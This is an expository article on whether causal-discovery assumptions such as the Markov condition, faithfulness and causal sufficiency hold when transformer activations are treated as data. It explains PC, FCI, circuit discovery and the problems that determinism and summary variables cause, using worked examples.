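# Do the assumptions of causal discovery hold inside a transformer?

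## What causal discovery assumes and what a transformer computes

Causal discovery means inferring which variables cause which from data, usually data collected without experiments. Researchers use it where experiments are too expensive or impossible, and over three decades they have applied it in genomics, epidemiology, ecology and neuroscience. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. To predict a word from a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and anyone with a copy of the model can record all of them.

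Several research groups have therefore treated a transformer's internal numbers as a dataset for causal discovery. The case for believing the resulting graph rests on three assumptions: the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency. In most applications, nobody can check them. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) describes such assumptions as "frequently impossible to verify in practice" and gives causal sufficiency as its example. Because a transformer's whole mechanism is open to inspection, researchers can investigate whether each assumption is true of it, instead of only judging whether it is plausible, as epidemiologists usually must.

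### Causal graphs and d-separation

In a causal graph, the nodes are variables, the arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables you can reach from it by following arrows. As Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes explain in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (2019), X → Y implies that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, X and Y will vary together when someone forces X to vary, but not when someone forces Y to vary.

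A structural causal model adds a function for each variable. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write it as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is an exogenous term, a random quantity from outside the model that covers whatever the parents leave unexplained. All the randomness comes in through these U terms, since the functions themselves are deterministic. The sign := marks an assignment, which nobody may rearrange like an ordinary equation. Altitude sets the temperature at a weather station, but heating the station does not raise the mountain. An intervention replaces one assignment with a constant and leaves the others as they were.

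Observation alone shows only which variables depend on each other, and causal discovery uses three small patterns to infer arrows from those dependences. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third, as when rain wets the road and the wet road lengthens braking distances. In a fork, one cause has two effects. National wealth, for example, probably drives both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, which is the usual explanation of their correlation. In a collider, two causes share an effect, as when either a flat battery or an empty tank stops a car from starting. Unlike in the other two patterns, learning about the middle variable in a collider can make the outer two dependent. A car's battery and fuel level are unrelated, but once a driver knows that the car will not start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

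| Pattern | Arrows | X and Y on their own | X and Y given Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| Fork | X ← Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y | independent | dependent |

The rule of d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A set S of variables d-separates two variables outside S if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S.

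### The three assumptions

The Markov condition holds if every variable, given its parents, is independent of all its non-descendants. Equivalently, the joint distribution factorises along the graph:

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(X₁ | PA₁) × … × p(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Equivalently, two variables are independent given S whenever S d-separates them. We can therefore use the condition to derive testable independences from a graph. For example, the chain X → Z → Y implies that X and Y are independent given Z, so if they are dependent given Z, the chain is wrong. On its own, the condition can never justify leaving an arrow out, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no d-separations and so satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data look like.

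Faithfulness is the converse: every independence in the data is one that d-separation in the graph implies. It gives the passage back, from data to graph, because it lets an analyst take an observed independence as proof that an arrow is missing. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen show how it can fail with a linear model in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly and by way of X₂. With numbers put in, the model might be

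X₁ := U₁,  X₂ := 2X₁ + U₂,  X₃ := −2X₁ + X₂ + U₃

Substituting X₂ into the last line gives X₃ = U₂ + U₃, which does not contain X₁. X₁ and X₃ are therefore independent, although two causal paths connect them. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) lists deterministic relations among variables as another case in which faithfulness fails. This case matters here because a transformer's activations are deterministic functions of the prompt.

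Causal sufficiency says that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. In a structural causal model it takes the form of a condition on the exogenous terms, that they are jointly independent:

p(U₁, …, Uₙ) = p(U₁) × … × p(Uₙ)

An omitted common cause would enter two of the U terms and make them dependent. Sufficiency rules this out, and in a graph without cycles, independent U terms guarantee that the Markov condition holds among the measured variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate what can go wrong without sufficiency, using two genes that correlate equally strongly with some trait. One gene causes the trait, while the other only shares a hidden cause with it. The correlations don't show which gene is the cause, but knocking out the first changes the trait and knocking out the second does not.

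### The PC algorithm

When all three assumptions hold, d-separations in the graph match independences in the data one to one. Two variables then have an arrow between them exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this fact to search for the graph.

Suppose the true graph is the collider X → Z ← Y and the analyst has only observational data on the three variables. PC starts from the complete graph, with undirected edges X–Y, X–Z and Y–Z. It first tests each pair without conditioning on the third variable, finds X and Y independent, deletes the edge between them, and records that it needed no other variable to separate them. It then tests the surviving pairs given the third variable. X and Z remain dependent given Y, as do Y and Z given X, so both edges stay, leaving X–Z–Y. If Z were the middle of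 a chain or a fork, separating X from Y would have required conditioning on Z. It did not, so Z must be a collider, and PC directs the edges as X → Z ← Y, which matches the true graph.

Now suppose the true graph is the chain X → Z → Y. All three pairs are dependent without conditioning, so PC deletes no edges in the first round. In the second round it finds that X and Y are independent given Z and removes the edge between them, this time recording Z as the separator. Z is therefore not a collider, but the data can't distinguish between X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y, because all three imply the same single independence. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and PC returns the whole class as one graph with some edges left undirected.

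This ambiguity matters less for activations than elsewhere. Later layers of a network cannot affect earlier ones in the same pass, so if X, Z and Y come from successive layers, only the chain from X through Z to Y is possible. Bang and Didelez (2025) study this kind of ordering in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*. The analyst sorts variables into tiers and forbids arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. Their examples are health studies that follow people from childhood to old age, but they note that the results hold for any data with a tiered order. The order also reduces the number of tests, because if a set of variables separates two variables, such a set can always be found in the past of one of them. The main remaining task is to find which arrows exist.

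PC is guaranteed to converge to the true equivalence class as the sample grows if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, there are no hidden common causes, the samples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and its independence decisions are correct in the limit. With finite data, those decisions are the weak point. Testing independence given several continuous variables is hard, and an early mistake affects later steps because each one builds on the edges that remain. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one wrong test can affect the entire structure.

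A failed assumption causes the same kind of error even with unlimited data. In the cancellation example above, PC finds X₁ and X₃ independent and deletes the edge between them. Because it separated them without conditioning on X₂, it labels X₂ a collider. The output is X₁ → X₂ ← X₃, which omits one true arrow and reverses another.

### When common causes may be hidden

The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm drops the assumption of causal sufficiency and keeps faithfulness. It begins like PC, then runs extra independence tests and applies a longer list of orientation rules. The extra tests are needed because PC's way of choosing which sets to test can miss a separating set when some variables are hidden. FCI outputs a partial ancestral graph, which differs from an ordinary causal graph in what the ends of its edges mean. If inclusion in the dataset does not depend on the variables under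 study, an arrowhead at B on the edge between A and B means that B does not cause A, even indirectly, and a tail at A means that A causes B, perhaps through intermediate variables. A circle means that the independences do not determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail. A double-headed edge A ↔ B means that neither variable causes the other and that they share a hidden cause.

Glymour and colleagues give an example in which FCI detects an unmeasured variable. X causes Y, W causes Z, and a hidden U causes both Y and Z. The data show that X is independent of Z and that W is independent of Y. Using the same collider reasoning as PC, FCI puts arrowheads at Y on the edges from X and Z, and at Z on the edges from Y and W. The edge between Y and Z therefore has an arrowhead at each end, which only a hidden common cause can explain. The ends at X and W keep their circles because independences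 alone can't settle whether X causes Y or the two only share another hidden cause. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) points out that even a fully directed edge A → B in such a graph means only that A is an ancestor of B, and the two may also share a hidden cause.

### From prompt to prediction

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up for each token a vector of d numbers, its embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe everything after that as a series of additions. Each token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer takes the current sum as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back, in two steps:

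mid = x + attention(x),  then  x_new = mid + MLP(mid)

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. For the token at position i, a head multiplies the residual vector by one matrix to get a query qᵢ. It uses two other matrices to compute a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each position j up to and including i. The score of position j is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by a final matrix, and adds the product to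 the residual stream at position i.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward block) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the neuron activations, and maps these back to d dimensions with a second matrix. In current models, a normalisation step precedes each of the two blocks. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, changing one entry changes all of them after normalisation. At the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary item, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

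Single neurons are awkward variables for any analysis, since most respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train afterwards to pull them apart. It takes an activation vector h and computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b),  ĥ = Df + c

where f has many more entries than h, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the gap between h and its reconstruction ĥ plus a penalty on the size of f, so that only a few entries are active for any given input. Those entries are the SAE features, and each corresponds to a direction in activation space, a column of D. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give "related to sports" and particular grammatical structures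 as typical contents of a feature. The reconstruction is never exact. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which the part that SAEs missed came to between 1 and 15% of the variance, and an analysis restricted to SAE features leaves that part out.

### Why look for a graph with known wiring

Every part of this computation can be inspected. The architecture determines the wiring graph, which records which components can feed into which. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) accepts that this graph can be treated as the model's full causal graph, but objects that in practice it is too large to interpret directly.

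The residual stream is a further reason. Every component adds its output to a shared sum, and every later component takes that sum as input, so the causal graph has an arrow from each component to every later one. Only heads in the same layer, which run in parallel, have no arrows between them. A modest model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, has 156 components and 11,298 pairs in which one can feed the other, before counting token positions, embeddings or outputs. A graph this dense implies almost no independences and is equally compatible with nearly every behaviour the model could show.

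So researchers look for a circuit, the part of the wiring graph that produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually do this by intervening on the model. ACDC, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), goes through the connections one by one, replaces what flows along each with its value from another prompt (activation patching), and removes the connection if the output barely changes. Yin and colleagues note that ACDC resembles PC, which also starts with too many edges and deletes some. But ACDC decides which to delete by experiment, while PC relies on independences in passively collected data.

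Testing each connection by experiment takes much more computation as models grow, and more still with SAE features, which far outnumber neurons. This is the main argument for discovery from observation. Yin and colleagues run the model once on each prompt, store the activations, and use a sparse form of linear regression to find which earlier activations predict which later ones. They write that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold "only approximately" in transformers, so they present the regression as a stand-in for the model's computation and do not claim the guarantees of causal discovery. That description is fair, but it leaves open how much we can conclude from the presence or absence of an edge in the result.

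### The network and the world behind the text

Yin and colleagues want a graph of the network's own computation, in which the nodes are neurons, heads or SAE features and an arrow means that changing one component would change another. Other work uses a transformer's internals to infer the causal structure of whatever produced the text. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues study a GPT model that had learned to predict moves in Othello and chess. They compute a covariance matrix from the last layer's attention weights, run independence tests on it, and obtain a partial ancestral graph whose nodes are the moves. In one Othello game, the graph has arrows from the moves they number 0 and 1 to move 3. This agrees with the rules, since move 3 was legal only because of discs that those two moves had placed or flipped.

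An arrow between two moves represents a relationship in Othello and does not identify which heads computed anything. Even a complete circuit for predicting moves would not by itself show what makes a move legal. A model might predict well from a statistical shortcut, and the graph of its computation would then have no counterpart in the game.

The assumptions also mean different things for the two targets. Causal sufficiency fails for the network's computation if the analyst leaves out an activation that feeds two of the recorded ones, and for the game if something with no token of its own, such as a player's plan, shaped several moves. Anyone with the model can test whether an arrow is real by intervening on a component, but a claim about the world behind ordinary text needs evidence from that world. Claims about Othello are easier to check because the game's rules supply the answer.

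### Two meanings of faithfulness

Interpretability researchers use the word "faithfulness" differently, calling an explanation faithful if it matches what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues use the word this way when they report that many researchers regard attention weights as unfaithful explanations. Yin and colleagues also use it this way, even though their method derives from causal discovery. "Explanation faithfulness" is a clearer name for this property, because "faithfulness" alone can then refer to the statistical assumption.

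Neither property implies the other, as the cancellation example shows. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ were three components of a network, the true graph would be a perfectly faithful explanation of how they interact, but their distribution would violate faithfulness because it contains an independence that the graph does not imply. Conversely, with Gaussian exogenous terms, the distribution is faithful to the collider that PC returns, since the only independence in the data is the one that the collider implies. But the collider is a false explanation, because it has X₃ acting on X₂, and changing X₃ in an experiment would not change X₂.

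## Choosing the variables and the prompts, and whether the Markov condition follows

Every analysis of a transformer starts with choosing which of its numbers to treat as variables and which prompts to run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that claims about a model's internals are ambiguous unless researchers specify which variables and interventions they mean. In causal discovery, the choice of variables and prompts also determines whether the Markov condition holds.

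One model can yield many datasets. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on 8,551 sentences from a collection of grammaticality judgements. After each layer, the model has 768 numbers for every token. SAEs turn these into 32,768 features, almost four for every sentence in the dataset. The researchers averaged each feature over each sentence's tokens, so each sentence became one row of data. Using one row per token would have given far more rows, but PC's guarantee requires independent draws, and tokens from the same sentence are not independent.

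### Where the variation comes from

Yin and colleagues point out that running the same prompt twice produces identical activations. The activations in a dataset therefore vary only because the prompts do, so the choice of prompts determines the activations' probability distribution. Two neurons that are independent over one set of prompts may be strongly dependent over another.

Randomness enters between passes. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. The draw happens after every activation in the pass has been computed, so the token has an effect only from the next pass on, as part of the input. An analyst who studies single passes can therefore ignore sampling, but a graph of a whole generated paragraph needs a variable for every sampled token, with the random draw as its exogenous term.

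The case for the Markov condition rests on a theorem that the condition holds in any graph without cycles whose exogenous terms are independent. Mooij and Claassen state it formally in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020). If the variables are ordered so that causes come before effects, everything before Xᵢ is a function of earlier exogenous terms, and so is independent of Uᵢ, the exogenous term of Xᵢ. Once the parents of Xᵢ have fixed values, only Uᵢ can still change it, so the other earlier variables carry no further information about it. This argument still holds if Uᵢ is constant, because a constant is independent of everything, so the theorem also covers activations that are deterministic functions of their parents.

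The wiring graph has no cycles within a pass, so the Markov condition follows if the exogenous terms are independent of each other. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats a feedforward network as a structural causal model whose exogenous variables act only on the input neurons. In a transformer the inputs are the token embeddings, so it would be enough for the embeddings to be independent of each other.

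### From separate words to one prompt

The token embeddings at different positions in a prompt are not independent, because words in a text predict each other. Suppose that half the prompts in a dataset begin with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles", and that each word is one token. If the first two embeddings are separate roots of the graph (variables without parents), the Markov condition implies that they are independent. But the first word determines the second in this dataset, so the condition fails before the first layer has computed anything. An analyst who assumed the condition would have to explain the correlation by adding an arrow between the two embeddings, which the network does not contain.

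Published circuits can include links between words that are merely correlated. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues' regression linked a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They call the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle dependent inputs when measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) reports an argument that one such measure, the Shapley value, should treat the inputs of a simple feedforward network as independent, because the network has no arrows among them. That is reasonable for an experiment in which someone sets each input separately, but discovery from observation relies on observed text, where the words are still dependent. *On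 Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead joins a causal graph of the inputs to the network's graph and assumes that the inputs have no hidden common causes. For prose, this would require a causal model of how people write, and the assumption would be hard to defend when a topic or an author's intention shapes many words at once.

It is simpler to make the whole prompt one variable, P. The embedding at each position is then a function of P, and only P's exogenous term varies. The other exogenous terms are constant, so all the terms are independent and the theorem applies however strongly the words correlate. The graph in the example is now the fork E₁ ← P → E₂, which does not imply that the two embeddings are independent. Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables*, make the general point that dependence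 inside a group of variables cannot violate the Markov condition for a graph whose nodes are whole groups.

With the prompt P in the graph, the Markov condition implies fewer independencies. Every activation is a descendant of P, so a set of variables can d-separate two activations only if it blocks every path by which the prompt reaches both. Leaving P out of the analysis makes it an unrecorded common cause, and conditioning on it fixes every activation at once.

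Treating parts of the prompt as separate roots can be legitimate if the analyst designs the prompts. In a template such as "[name] went to the [place]", the two slots are independent if the analyst draws names and places independently. But if the analyst then keeps only the prompts that the model answers correctly, the selection depends on both slots and can make them dependent, just as battery charge and fuel level become dependent among cars that won't start. If the whole prompt P is the root, the same filter only changes the distribution of P, and the theorem still applies.

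The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has objected to the Markov condition because a cause may act by chance and still produce two effects together. For example, a factory process might yield a chemical only some of the time, and yield a pollutant on exactly those occasions. The chemical and the pollutant would then be correlated even given that the process ran. This cannot happen within a forward pass, which involves no chance. It can happen across passes, because two activations in the next pass both depend on which token the software sampled, and so remain correlated given only the probabilities from the previous pass. Including the sampled token as a variable removes the problem.

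### How a summary breaks the condition

If the prompt is the root variable, the full set of activations satisfies the Markov condition. Analysts rarely record the full set, and a summary of it can violate the condition even when it covers every layer.

Suppose a network starts with two numbers, x and y, each set to 0 or 1 by an independent coin flip, and its layers copy the pair forward. Each layer's state depends only on the state before it, so the computation is a chain from layer 1 through layer 2 to layer 3. An analyst records x at layer 1, x + y at layer 2 and x at layer 3.

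| x | y | Recorded at layer 1 | Recorded at layer 2 | Recorded at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In a chain, layers 1 and 3 should be independent given layer 2. But when the layer-2 record is 1, the layer-1 record is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the layer-3 record always matches it. Given the order of the layers, PC would draw a false arrow from layer 1 straight to layer 3. All the information passed through layer 2, but the analyst's record left out the part of that layer's state that distinguished x from y. PC would also delete the true arrow from layer 2 to layer 3, but that error comes from determinism, since x at layer 1 already determines x at layer 3.

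The failure does not depend on exact copying. In an example from Wahl and colleagues, a group W contains two independent variables, and two further variables depend on it:

Y := W₁ + 2W₂ + U_Y,  Z := W₁ + 2W₂ + U_Z

Y and Z are independent given both members of W, but not given only their mean, because the mean leaves W₂ uncertain and both Y and Z contain W₂. If all four random terms are standard normal, the correlation between Y and Z given the mean is 1/3. Conditioning on the weighted sum W₁ + 2W₂ instead would have made them independent. The mean lacks the property that Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) call "aggregation sufficiency" in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, which is that the summaries are conditionally independent whenever the original groups are. The right weights are hard to choose in practice because they depend on what the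 later variables use, which is part of what the analyst hopes to discover.

Averaging over tokens carries the same risk. Suppose a layer-2 neuron has the value x at the sentence's subject and y at its verb, and a layer-3 head copies only the value at the subject. The average over the two positions, (x + y)/2, does not determine x. An earlier neuron that carried x alone will therefore still help predict the head's output after we condition on the average, and the analysis may return an arrow that skips layer 2. Averaging gives every prompt the same number of columns, whatever its length, but it discards the differences between positions that attention uses.

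Summary variables also face a conceptual objection, usually illustrated with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The effect of raising the total depends on which part goes up, so the total is arguably not a cause at all. The same objection applies to the average of a feature over tokens, since an experimenter could raise it at the subject or at the full stop, with different results. Ninad and colleagues reply that a summary may still serve as a statistical tool, provided the conclusion is about the underlying vector. An analyst could then report that the feature, somewhere in the prompt, influences the output. This answers the conceptual objection, but the statistical problem remains, because a summary that loses the wrong information produces false arrows however it is interpreted.

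### Whole layers as variables

Recording every variable avoids the problem. Wahl and colleagues prove that if the Markov condition holds for individual variables, it also holds for the vectors formed by sorting all the variables into groups. If each group is one layer's entire residual stream across all token positions, the groups form a chain and the condition is guaranteed.

The variables have to include the residual vectors at all positions, not just the last token, because attention in later layers brings in information from earlier positions that never passed through the last token's vector. A layer's SAE features are also an incomplete record, because they don't reconstruct the layer's activations exactly.

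A graph of whole layers satisfies the Markov condition, but we learn almost nothing from it because the architecture already gives us the chain. The condition is also hard to test at this level. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small, one layer's state contains 15,360 numbers, and a test of whether layers 1 and 3 are independent given layer 2 would have to condition on all of them. Ninad and colleagues find that even when every relationship is linear and Gaussian, it is difficult to get both few false positives and good power from tests on vectors in small samples.

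A natural compromise is to use heads and MLPs as the variables, treating each one's output across all positions as a vector. The Markov condition carries over to these groups. But the graph is so dense that almost the only independence it implies is between heads in the same layer, given everything upstream. The arrow directions are best taken from the order of the layers, because the independences among groups can lead to colliders with no causal interpretation (Parviainen and Kaski, *Learning Structures of Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups*, 2015).

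### Mixing prompts from different tasks

Pooling prompts makes a dataset larger and more varied, but it also creates correlations. Suppose two features are each active on 90% of translation prompts and 10% of arithmetic prompts, and are independent within each task. In an equal mixture of the two tasks, each feature is active on half the prompts. If the features were independent in the mixture, both would be active on 25% of prompts, but both are active on 41%. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) describes the general problem that two variables may be impossible to separate in the pooled data even when none of the component graphs has an arrow between them.

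*Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* (Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler, 2020) shows that when populations have different causal graphs, as subtypes of a disease might, no single graph can in general represent the pooled data faithfully. A transformer is an easier case in one respect, because its weights are the same for every prompt. The full wiring graph, with the prompt as its root, satisfies the Markov condition for any mixture of prompts. The problem arises when an analyst wants one small circuit for all prompts, because different prompts may use different parts of the wiring.

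Attention makes this likely. A head may give a position a weight near 1 in one context and near 0 in another, so that the value at that position matters only in the first. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, study the same structure in the form

Y := 1(R) · X + U

where 1(R) is 1 in one context and 0 in the other, so the arrow from X to Y exists only when the switch is on. They contrast this with an arrow that merely seems to vanish. In their example, Y depends on temperature only above freezing, and the winter data contain no temperatures above freezing. The mechanism is the same all year, but nobody could detect it from winter data alone. A ReLU neuron whose input stays negative on every arithmetic prompt behaves in exactly this way. Intervention distinguishes the cases: pushing the neuron's input above zero restores its effect, while changing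 the value at an ignored position does almost nothing as long as the attention weight stays near zero.

Researchers disagree about how much circuits really differ between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, circuits for prompts built from the same template overlapped substantially, while circuits from different templates shared almost nothing. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found distinct families of circuits, not a universal one, for indirect object identification, in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. Templates became easier to tell apart as the researchers described the circuits in finer detail.

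By contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions, and found that on average 73% of the relevant attention heads were the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different parts may still do the same job. It tested this on models trained to use one of two routes, either finding the answer in the prompt or recalling it from memory, depending on a cue token. Circuits for the same route had a Jaccard overlap (shared parts divided by all parts of either) of 0.79, against 0.21 across routes. A circuit found on one sample of prompts worked almost perfectly on another sample for the same route, but much less well for the other route. When ordinary prompts differed only in how common their words were, circuits transferred with scores between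 0.81 and 0.99, which suggests a single mechanism.

The transfer results are better evidence than the overlap figures, because overlap depends heavily on how researchers find the circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two methods applied to the same task found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods, applied to two different tasks, found circuits with an overlap of 0.56. The choice of variable also matters, because the same heads and MLPs recurred from prompt to prompt but individual neurons mostly did not. Pooling prompts is therefore safer for analyzing heads than for analyzing neurons, and safer across wordings of one task than across tasks.

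An analyst who has to pool data from several tasks can add a variable that labels the dataset each row came from, as Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) suggest in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*. In the translation and arithmetic example, conditioning on a task label makes the two features independent again. An arrow from the label to a feature does not represent anything the network computes. If the tasks are not known in advance, clustering can supply the labels. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped unlabelled prompts from four tasks in three models, and every cluster contained prompts from a single task. Many clusters contained only one variant of a task, so an analyst who fits a separate graph to each cluster may have few prompts per graph.

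## Deterministic computation and the failure of faithfulness

The Markov condition can hold in a system without randomness, but faithfulness fails more easily. Once a component's parents have fixed values, the component is a constant, and a constant is independent of every other variable, including those the component directly affects. This independence violates faithfulness because the true graph has an arrow from the component to each variable it directly affects, and so does not imply that they are independent.

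### How PC loses the end of a chain

Suppose X is a fair coin flip, Y copies X, and Z copies Y correctly 90% of the time. The true graph is the chain X → Y → Z, which implies that X carries no further information about Z once Y is known. But Y also carries no further information about Z once X is known, because X determines Y.

PC keeps all three edges in its first round because every pair is dependent. In the second round, it finds X and Z independent given Y and correctly deletes the edge between them. It also finds Y and Z independent given X, and deletes the true edge Y–Z. This leaves X and Y connected and Z isolated. The resulting graph implies that Z is independent of both X and Y, which contradicts the first round of tests. Günther and colleagues use this kind of chain to show that PC is unsound when relations are deterministic.

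To find the right edges, PC needs only adjacency faithfulness, the weaker assumption that variables with an arrow between them stay dependent whatever we condition on. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations as one of the ways this assumption fails too.

The same thing happens with real data. In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran PC on US census records for 3,000 people. Two of the five variables were annual income and adjusted annual income, which is income multiplied by a constant. PC connected the two income variables only to each other, so income appeared unrelated to age, sex and occupation.

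### Why no other graph fits

PC's failure on the chain leaves open whether some other graph would match the independences. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show that in general none does. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus independent noise. Three things are then true:

- Z is independent of X given Y, because only the mean affects Z.
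- Z is independent of Y given X, because the list fixes the mean.
- Z is not independent of X and Y taken together.

These facts contradict the intersection property of d-separation. If Y d-separates Z from X, and X d-separates Z from Y, then Z must be d-separated from both X and Y without conditioning on anything.

To see why, suppose a path from Z to X or Y is open with nothing conditioned on. The path then contains no colliders. Suppose also that, starting from Z, it reaches X before Y. The stretch from Z to X has no colliders and does not pass through Y, so conditioning on Y cannot block it, and Y does not d-separate Z from X after all. The same argument works with X and Y exchanged. The property therefore holds in every graph, so no graph can have exactly the independences in the example.

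Probability distributions also obey the intersection property when every combination of values has positive probability. Determinism makes some combinations impossible. For example, the list (1, 3) can't have a mean of 5. The argument also applies to the coin chain, because it doesn't depend on using the mean.

### Does any faithful graph exist for a network?

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 forum post on finding circuits, argues that "no faithful DAG exists over network activations" because each layer fully determines the neurons in the next (a DAG is a directed graph without cycles). The premise is right, but whether the conclusion holds depends on which activations the analyst records.

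When the variables are whole layers, layer 3 is independent of layer 1 given layer 2, and of layer 2 given layer 1, but it depends on the two together. This choice of variables therefore guarantees the Markov condition and rules out faithfulness.

For individual components, the wiring graph is unfaithful whenever the record includes all the parents of some component and also something that the component feeds, but a different graph may still be faithful. Suppose the residual stream X holds two independent coin flips, a and b. An MLP computes Y = a, and a later component computes Z = Y + b. The only independence in these data is between Y and Z given X, which is also the only one that the fork Y ← X → Z implies. So a faithful graph exists, contrary to the forum post, but it is wrong because it has no arrow from Y to Z, although changing Y in an experiment would change Z.

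A sparse selection of neurons may not have this problem. An MLP neuron in GPT-2 small takes 768 inputs. If an analyst records 50 neurons from scattered layers, most of each neuron's inputs go unrecorded, and they give it some variation that the other 49 neurons do not explain. This variation serves as noise. But the unrecorded inputs usually feed several of the recorded neurons, which violates causal sufficiency.

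Some small sets of variables are deterministic anyway. The attention weights that a head assigns from one position add up to 1, so any one of them can be calculated from the others. Layer normalisation makes the entries of a vector add up to zero before the learned scale and shift are applied. Ninad and colleagues point out that faithfulness may still hold between vectors when there are such relations within them, so treating each vector as one variable can help. It does not help when one vector determines another.

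### A layer's state identifies the prompt

So far, determinism has run forwards, from earlier activations to later ones. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the map from prompts to the final vector at the last token is injective in standard language models, meaning that different prompts give different vectors. This holds with probability 1 over the random initial weights and after any finite number of training steps, even though normalisation and attention can each map different inputs to the same output.

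The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so one choice of weights that gives the prompts different vectors rules out the first possibility. For instance, if the prompts first differ at some earlier position, a head can attend almost entirely to that position. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of choosing weights that give both prompts the same vector, and the proof also shows that gradient descent does not move the weights there. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, and it fails if two tokens have exactly the same embedding.

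Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small's hidden states, with every token correct.

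The last-token vector is a function of any layer's full state, so each layer's full state must identify the prompt too. Conditioning on a whole layer therefore fixes every activation in both earlier and later layers. For example, a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9 are independent given all of layer 6, regardless of what the heads compute.

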